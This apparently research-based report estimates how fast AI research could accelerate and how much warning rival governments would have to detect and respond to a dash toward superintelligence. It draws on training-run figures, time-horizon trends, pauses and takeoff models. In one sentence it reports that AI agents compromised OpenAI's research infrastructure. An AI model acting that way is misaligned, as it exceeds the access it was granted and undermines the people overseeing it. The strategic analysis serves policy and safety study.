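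The danger is smaller if weak evidence triggers only steps that a government can reverse. In the example with monthly signs, analysts are 20% sure in month 8 of the dash and 90% sure in month 13. A government that starts deliberating in month 13 responds in month 17. If it uses the five months before that to prepare an attack and settle most of the arguments, and then needs only one month to decide, it responds in month 15 and still attacks only on strong evidence.

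Standing options, such as a cyberattack approved in advance, would save time in the same way. Hackers could gain access to a rival's systems years before anyone needed it. But the rival might find the intruders and could not tell whether they were there as a precaution or to begin an attack. Access also has to be renewed whenever the target changes its software. A Cold War passage reproduced by the blog Isegoria describes another drawback. A force that can react within 15 minutes may be a powerful deterrent, but it presents leaders with an "awful choice" whenever they think they have warning but are not quite sure.

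AI could help analysts search satellite images, purchase records and intercepted messages. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a university institute in Singapore, predicts that AI will speed up detection much more than interpretation. Leaders would still have to judge the other side's intentions and consult their allies, and they might feel pressure to do something visible before they understood what they had seen. The rival would react, and analysts would then have to interpret a situation that their own government had changed. The commentary suggests considering four things before acting on such a warning: whether others will see the response, whether the government can reverse it, whether it creates commitments, and whether it closes off other choices.

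Automated warning could also produce more alarms than anyone could investigate. A system that checked 200 data centers every day and was wrong about 0.1% of the time would raise 73 false alarms a year. Analysts who had dismissed the first 72 would probably be slow to believe a real one. Human review is worth the delay, because a full day of checking would use up only about half of one percent of a six-month dash. RSIS recalls that when Soviet warning systems falsely indicated a missile attack in 1983, people had only minutes to doubt them.

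A direct line to the rival could shorten assessment by letting officials ask for an explanation. On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines with China as one safeguard against the dangers of AI, according to *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026). A hotline would be most useful against false alarms. If analysts noticed a change in the pattern of work at a Chinese site, the Chinese government could say that the operator was testing new equipment and offer an inspection.

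A government with something to hide could use the same line to delay a response, since each reassuring answer might take a week to check. It might also refuse to answer, as China's defense minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Even an official who does answer may not know what a private laboratory is doing. Governments could limit the delay by agreeing beforehand to accept an explanation only if inspectors can visit the site within a few days.

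## Measurements of how fast AI projects move now

The faster a rival's AI project moves, the more a government loses by waiting a few days for inspectors. In 2026, AI companies and independent evaluators published far more than before about the speed of AI research. The leading American companies still disclose little about how long their training runs take, so the best figures on this come from a Chinese company and from older models.

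### How long a run takes

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that pretraining its V3 model took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 54 days.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers reported that this stage took about 198 hours for a preliminary version of R1, the model that surprised Washington, and 80 hours for R1 itself. Together, the two runs took less than 12 days on 512 chips, a quarter of the V3 cluster, not counting the experiments that came first.

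Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of the work. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed about as much computing going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining, so this stage could now last weeks or months. Even so, new models can follow each other quickly. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI needed longer than that just to train GPT-4.

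The length of a run depends on how many chips the developer gives it:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × efficiency).

Efficiency is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Suppose a run needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ a second, so 100,000 of them at 40% efficiency would finish in 87 days. Doubling or quadrupling the chips would cut the time to a half or a quarter if efficiency stayed the same. But larger clusters spend more time passing data between chips, so the third column is based on assumed efficiencies of 36% for twice as many chips and 30% for four times as many.

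| H100-equivalents | Days at 40% efficiency | Days with falling efficiency | Operations possible in 87 days at 40% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 87 | 87 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 200,000 | 43 | 48 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 400,000 | 22 | 29 | 12 × 10²⁶ |

Developers have mostly used extra chips to train larger models, as in the last column, so runs have grown longer even as computing power has multiplied. A government in a hurry could instead use extra chips to shorten the run, and it might not have to wait long for them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could in principle finish the run in 11 days at 30% efficiency, though extra chips eventually stop helping because parts of training have to happen in sequence.

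In the earlier example, assessment, decision and action took six months, about twice as long as the slowest run in the table.

### The length of task AI can finish

The time before and between large runs depends on how quickly a company can do research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much of this work AI might do alone. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. A system with a 27-hour horizon may take much less than 27 hours to finish such a task.

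Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 through 2025, by Cotra's account, they doubled a little less than twice a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

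Cotra, who now works at METR, puts the longest measured horizon in January 2026 at about five hours. A government that started from that figure and took ten months to respond would have faced systems with a horizon more than five times as long.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

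This matters to a government that wants to draw a red line at a particular horizon. When horizons double every 3.6 months, they take more than four months to grow by a factor of 2.3. Two competent teams of analysts could therefore disagree by several months about when a rival crossed the line, even if both could test the rival's best model. Very capable models are also the hardest to measure, because METR has fewer long tasks and has often had to estimate how long people would take to do them. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

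The doublings also do not all represent the same gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 26 AI systems and 228 tasks and found that half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for the systems than two-minute ones. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of METR's trend look more impressive than it was, but the growth since March 2025 has been above half an hour.

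A more serious limit is the kind of task these measurements cover. METR added some tasks that require judgment, including designing new evaluations of AI systems, but its staff found none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because companies can check answers automatically.

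Ordinary research work also seems to be harder for AI than test questions. Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of a researcher's job, though it doesn't show that progress has been slow.

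### Models that outsiders have not seen

Most tests cover models that a company has already released, and by then it may have something better. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about nine weeks after it unveiled Mythos, which it had already had for some time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, tests of released models would miss growth by a factor of 1.5 over nine weeks and almost 4 over seven months.

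Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

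Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A foreign intelligence agency that tested every public model on its release day might therefore have missed the acceleration.

The evidence for that trend is mostly secret because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that a jump at Mythos followed by a more moderate acceleration would fit the published points quite well. dprkay also notes that two unreleased models share dates with public ones, and that their scores differ by about three weeks of progress. But this is one reader's guess about an anonymised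 chart, and it doesn't show how long Anthropic had used either unreleased model.

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence of acceleration, the results of testing 13 models on text from its own codebase that they had not seen in training. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Nine months at the new rate bring about as much improvement as five years at the old one.

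Predicting one company's code better is not the same as doing better research, and a developer would probably improve on this test anyway by training its models on more code. The change began around February, and outsiders learned of it in November because OpenAI chose to tell them. If a developer were rushing to finish a dangerous project, nine months would be a very long time for rivals to take to detect it.

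### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research and development AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

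That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Those ratings may be wrong about who led a piece of work, and changing the rating model between months could create part of the trend. Still, an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for small errors to explain.

The share of work done by AI does not directly measure how much it speeds up a project. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if AI also helped people with their share or tried ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for, and smaller if people had to spend time correcting its mistakes.

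OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, AI agents at the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per active researcher also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot over that time.

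An hour of an agent's work contributes less than one might infer from those numbers, since many agents need help or repeat each other's mistakes. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still did nearly all the high-level planning.

OpenAI published more figures in November, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. A company could already hand much of the routine monitoring of a large training run to AI, so fewer people would know about the run.

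People disagree about how much this speeds up a company. Staff who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Anthropic had thought the required speedup was far higher, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. METR later found a doubling, which fits the lower number more easily, but it inferred this mainly from research results, not from how fast the staff worked.

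### Four days on one problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematics problem about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

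If a dangerous AI project depended on solving a problem of this kind, governments would have no useful warning. Even Kennedy's advisers took longer than 88 hours to agree on the blockade of Cuba. OpenAI needed many copies of a model it already had, but no new building and, as far as outsiders could have seen, no unusual training run.

But mathematics is unusually well suited to such an effort. A computer can check a proof, so thousands of agents can explore different approaches and quickly discard the failures. Some problems in AI research are like this, such as making code run faster. Many others require an experiment that uses thousands of chips for days, and adding agents doesn't make the experiment finish sooner.

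The 88-hour figure may also leave out some of the work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished research he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that research. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from an idea that people had taken much longer to find.

Epoch AI found contrary evidence in November, when it gave six leading models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

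Epoch AI's work differs from developing a frontier model, and a company can use stronger models and far more computing. The standard was also demanding, so models that fell short of it may still be useful. But Epoch AI found the models weak at choosing questions and judging results, where METR and OpenAI also find that AI needs people. For now, a company rushing a project would probably still need experienced researchers to direct it, and their knowledge remains one of the few ways for a rival to learn what the chips are doing.

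### A six-week pause and its effect

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to improve later models.

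The AI Futures Project estimates that the pause would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). On that estimate, about 94% of the six weeks would produce no delay, probably because researchers keep running experiments during the pause. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned, so the delayed model may be better than the one they would have begun in November.

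The 14-day wait has a larger modeled effect if the company keeps to it throughout takeoff, because it applies again to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate the delay before superintelligence. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Modeled delay | Source |
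|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |

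Both analyses rely on the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Research could continue even during the longer waits, because the company could keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of a recursion from the most dangerous systems. Six waits would then add at most 84 days, and only if all research stopped during each one.

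OpenAI's experience in the summer gives some evidence of how a company adapts to a pause. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that training depended on. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

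In the following week, the computing that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2% as staff found other uses for the chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Some of the replacement work was presumably less valuable, so the company may have lost more than 2% of its research.

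### What a red line around training runs would catch

A large training run is an attractive red line because it is a definite event that needs a great deal of equipment. Rivals with a power meter at the site might recognise it within a day. Earlier we considered a government that had agreed its response in advance and needed two and a half months to assess, decide and act. If it detected the 87-day run in the table that quickly, it could stop the run with about 11 days to spare. If the developer doubled the number of chips, the response would come about four weeks after the run had finished.

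Stopping the run might achieve little anyway. A cyberattack that ruined one pretraining run but left the data center working would resemble Anthropic's pause, because the researchers could use the chips for other experiments until they were ready to start again. Destroying the chips would be far more effective, since it would also stop the experiments and reinforcement learning, but it would be a much more serious attack.

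The modeled two or three days apply only to a short delay at a leading company that already has excellent models. A state that was behind and had no comparable model would be set back more by losing its first large run. A permanent limit on the size of runs would also differ from a six-week pause, because researchers would eventually use up the improvements they could make to existing models. And if pretraining continues to improve models as quickly as OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest, each month without it will set a project back more.

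A red line that counted only pretraining would still miss some important advances. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning on 512 chips, far too few to cross any red line that allowed ordinary commercial work. The red line would have to apply to the total computing used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, or a company could avoid it by shifting computing from one to another.

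Lifland favours a cap on all the computing a company uses for AI research, which would leave less room for such shifts. A waiting period would apply directly to the use of new models in research. But foreign governments would find it much harder to monitor compliance with either rule than to monitor a large training run. Satellite images would not show how a company divides its chips, or whether it had used a new model for research on day 5 or day 15.

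The figures Anthropic wants companies to publish would help with this if outsiders could check them. A company preparing a dash could falsify its figures or stop publishing them. If its competitors were still reporting every month, the missing figures might be an early sign of the dash, but the company might only be protecting its trade secrets.

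## Models of how fast automated AI research could run

Today's measurements show AI speeding up research that people still direct. To estimate how fast AI research could go without human direction, researchers build mathematical models, many adapted from the economics of innovation. Published estimates of how long takeoff would last, meaning the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, range from minutes to many years. Much of the disagreement comes from a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

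### The feedback loop

AI systems that do AI research can find better algorithms. These let the same chips run more such systems, or more capable ones, which then look for further improvements. This cycle can be fast because a company can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centers take years to plan and build.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, which is about how many AI systems produced in research trials of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output equals the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The 20 million figure could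 be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest improvements come first. Economists describe the balance with a simple equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β.

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because research effort doubles, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining problems are harder.

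The ratio λ ÷ β is called the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is above 1, the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The table shows how much this affects warning time. It assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

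| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time left after the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 11 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 45 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 26 months | 8.7 months |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 3.5 months |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 10 months | 12 days |

When progress accelerates, most of the improvement comes late. Suppose rivals notice the loop after five doublings and then take six months to assess the evidence, decide and act, as in the earlier example. They would finish almost three months before the tenth doubling if *r* were 1.2, but two and a half months after it if *r* were 1.4.

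The best available estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value below which progress would slow down. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill studied historical progress in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values well below 1.

Averaging the three areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that research would reach ten times its present pace about 17 months after full automation, when a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Less than two months later, the same formula gives infinite progress, so it must become inaccurate before then.

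The average relies on a high λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is at most 1 in the economic theory behind the equation, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If *r* stays the same but λ is 1, research takes about 23 months to reach ten times its present pace.

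The historical estimates may also be too high because computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on it. But most leave out improvements after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning and better tools, which could make them too low. The 4.5-month starting point is cautious too, since millions of AI researchers would probably speed up the first doubling.

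### How long takeoff might last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known description of a very fast takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014). Much like the equation above, his model divides the effort going into improving an AI by the difficulty of improving it to get the rate of improvement. He considered a fast takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. This could happen, for example, if AI were only one idea short of human level. Once somebody found that idea, the system might jump far past people, and nobody might notice anything unusual until it was too late.

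AI has since developed more gradually than in that example, through a long series of larger and better-trained models. Each new generation has so far needed a lot of computing power, which makes a takeoff lasting only minutes less likely. A late discovery could still let existing chips do far more.

Later work tries to estimate the speed from data. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which corresponds to *r* above 1 in the equation. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even with no new chips.

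In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden give about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These odds depend on how much room for improvement is left, which they estimated by interviewing people and asking others to review the answers. Davidson calls this estimate especially speculative and accepts that very dramatic explosions may deserve a higher probability.

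*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI agents make its algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI takes over the company's coding. The underlying model assumes that each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes about 70% as long as the one before.

The same group has since become less confident of such a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) divides the process into three stages. AI first automates coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers (a skill the group calls research taste), and finally improves itself without human researchers. A company with unlimited programmers but a fixed number of chips soon runs short of computing power for experiments, so further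 progress depends on choosing experiments well.

With the median settings, better research taste alone would not cause an explosion, because each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings get faster. In January 2026 the group corrected an error, which made the forecast takeoff slightly slower again. The forecasts also include growing supplies of chips, so AI could still reach superintelligence later even if the software loop does not sustain itself.

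Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results for factors the model leaves out, such as AI that helps to design and make chips. He estimated a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. On these odds, governments would probably have more than a year, but they could not safely count on it.

The starting points and assumptions differ so much that the estimates are hard to compare directly.

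| Source | Starting point | Estimate | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Roughly human-level AI | Minutes to days | No slow step in the loop |
| Forethought | Full automation of AI development | Much more advanced AI within months | Software progress continues on fixed computing power |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI better than people at coding | Less than a year to superintelligence | Each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last |
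| AI Futures Project, Lifland's view | Automated coding | 30% within a year, 60% within three | How fast AI's research taste improves |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Ten times today's pace in 17 months | *r* stays constant and nothing else limits progress |

Warning time is longer if a government counts it from when AI takes over coding rather than from full automation, because the count then includes the period in which people still choose the experiments. That could add a year or more, and the earlier date is more useful for a red line.

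These forecasts are also not measurements, and they can change a lot with a single assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project uses 33. It notes that changing one setting in the larger model, whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Lifland's odds also predate the 2026 measurements that showed AI research speeding up. Those measurements are more relevant to when takeoff begins than to how long it lasts, but they are a reason to take the fast end of the range seriously.

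Modelling the rest of the economy adds another route to acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both the extra research money that a growing economy provides and the direct feedback between different kinds of technology. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. But if the feedback is only just strong enough to cause a singularity, the acceleration may take many decades to become noticeable, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

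### What could slow the loop

Automated AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to come up with them. If experiments have to grow in step with the models, limited computing would prevent a software-only explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing needed for the final training run and for the experiments by the same proportion.

AI might partly get around the need for large experiments. Researchers already use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, and AI might learn to do this better. It could also concentrate on improvements that need more thought and fewer chips. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this bottleneck mixed and suggest requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI research agents. Of the possible bottlenecks,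 this one is the most useful to a rival government, because if experiments limit the pace of research, destroying half the chips would slow it a great deal.

Training takes time even when chips are plentiful. Ord defines the generation time as the time taken by one cycle of AI improving AI, and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it stays fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential, but only a limited number of improvements can build on each other before any given date.

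Suppose each generation doubles the quality of the software and no generation can take less than a month. In the table's fastest case, with *r* at 1.9, the ten doublings would take about 15 months instead of ten, and the last five would take five months instead of 12 days. This modest limit would restore most of the warning time lost to accelerating progress. If each generation brought a tenfold improvement, the same limit would add much less warning time.

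A company could avoid waiting for long training runs by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, or it could train more efficiently to reach the same capability sooner. An AI can rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He finds it plausible that a period of acceleration would end in very fast but steady exponential growth, followed by a plateau.

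Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A government could learn more from seeing a generation time fall from three months to three weeks than from another high test score. A foreign agency would have to get the figures through an agreement or spies.

Running more AI researchers at once may also bring diminishing benefits. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. AI researchers would likewise have to wait for each other's results and avoid duplicating work.

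The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the explosion follows the simple equation. If they improve more slowly than that number grows, but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If they improve more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Historical values of *r* can't show which of these would happen, because millions of new workers have never joined research at once.

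AI researchers should be easier to organise than people, since a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read all their records. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem show that large teams can already work together when a computer can check the answer. Trammell proposes giving the same research problem to increasingly large groups of agents and measuring the size at which adding more stops helping. A government could run this experiment domestically to learn how fast a rival's project might go.

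Problems may also get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them. AI agents have so far mostly found improvements that people could have found but hadn't got round to. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this to a robot picking the apples on the lowest branches. A company that sets its agents to work on a neglected part of its code may see a burst of progress that soon ends. Such bursts are likely to cause false alarms among rivals. The counterargument is that each new model can find more difficult improvements, and the estimates of *r* already allow for the average increase in difficulty.

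Data could limit progress more in some fields than in others. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Companies have turned to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training improves. It suits biology less, because even a more intelligent experimenter has to wait for cells to grow. Fast automated AI research might therefore produce systems that excel at AI engineering long before it produces systems that excel at biology or military command.

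Finally, a few tasks might resist automation and hold back everything else, though nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still be explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. METR (2026) considers most of these bottlenecks in a July note. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is least certain about how strongly better models speed up progress in algorithms, which *r* is also meant to capture.

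### From a superhuman researcher to a usable advantage

So far we have treated the dash as ending when the project's AI far exceeds human experts. But that AI doesn't change the military balance until it has designed something useful and somebody has built, tested and deployed it. If rivals can still respond during that interval, it adds to their warning time.

The interval could be long if people and organisations adapt slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, even if capabilities keep improving quickly.

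Their argument applies well to armed forces. A new drone is of little use until factories can make thousands of them, crews can operate and repair them, and commanders know how to use them. Officers who distrust an AI may ignore even its good advice. Chan and colleagues, who are much more worried about an explosion, accept that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology greatly, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. A government in a race could waive the regulation but would still have to run the experiments.

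The argument is weaker for a small group that needs no factory and little cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja list advanced missile defenses, next-generation drones and highly destructive cyberweapons among the things a superintelligence might provide. Missile defenses need sensors, interceptors and flight tests, which would probably take years and could be seen by satellites. But a cyberweapon is just code, and developing one is the kind of work AI does best, since an agent can check at once whether it has broken into a test system.

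In the 6-month dash, the project finished four months before rivals could respond, because the lags added up to ten months. If the project then needed a year to build and deploy a missile defense, the response would come eight months before the defense was ready. If it needed two weeks to prepare a cyberattack, the response would come three and a half months too late.

An early lead in hacking could also weaken the response. The rival could use its new AI to find intruders in its own networks and repair the flaws they relied on, so cyberattacks, the cheapest form of sabotage, might stop working first. Missiles would still reach the data center, but destroying it can ruin the project only before the model is finished. After that, the rival can keep copies elsewhere, and the attacker may have to find them or bomb the factories making the weapons.

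The United States used an atomic bomb in war three weeks after first testing one in July 1945, because it had already spent years building the plants that made the material. An AI project could go in the opposite order, producing an AI that can design a new weapon before the state has the factories to make it. Rivals could then watch for the factories being built, unless the state had prepared them in advance or could switch existing ones to the new design.

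The interval therefore gives the most warning of threats that need heavy industry and the least warning of software threats. It also helps only a government that knows the dash has succeeded. A government that missed the research might see a new weapons factory without realising why its rival had suddenly become so good at designing weapons.

### Takeoffs of years, months and days

The ten months of lags in the earlier example would have to shrink by very different amounts depending on the speed of takeoff. The table gives one workable combination for each of three speeds, assuming that takeoff makes up the whole dash.

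| | Lag in the earlier example | Takeoff of 3 years | Takeoff of 6 months | Takeoff of 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 months | 4 months | 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Assessment | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 3 days |
| Decision | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month | 1 day |
| Action | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 2 days |
| Total | 10 months | 10 months | 4.5 months | 7 days |
| Response margin | | 26 months | 1.5 months | 3 days |

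If takeoff lasted three years, rivals would not have to shorten any of their delays in detecting a project and responding to it. The main danger would be that officials used up the time arguing about what they saw, as they did for six years over Syria's reactor. Acceleration would make this danger worse, because the early part of a takeoff would look like ordinary progress and the last part would pass quickly.

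For a takeoff of six months, the total has to fall by more than four months. Faster detection alone would not be enough. Monitors that detected the change within two weeks would leave enough time if leaders also settled most of the decision in advance, cutting it from three months to one. Without monitors, detection would still take four months, so assessment, decision and action together would have to fall from six months to less than two.

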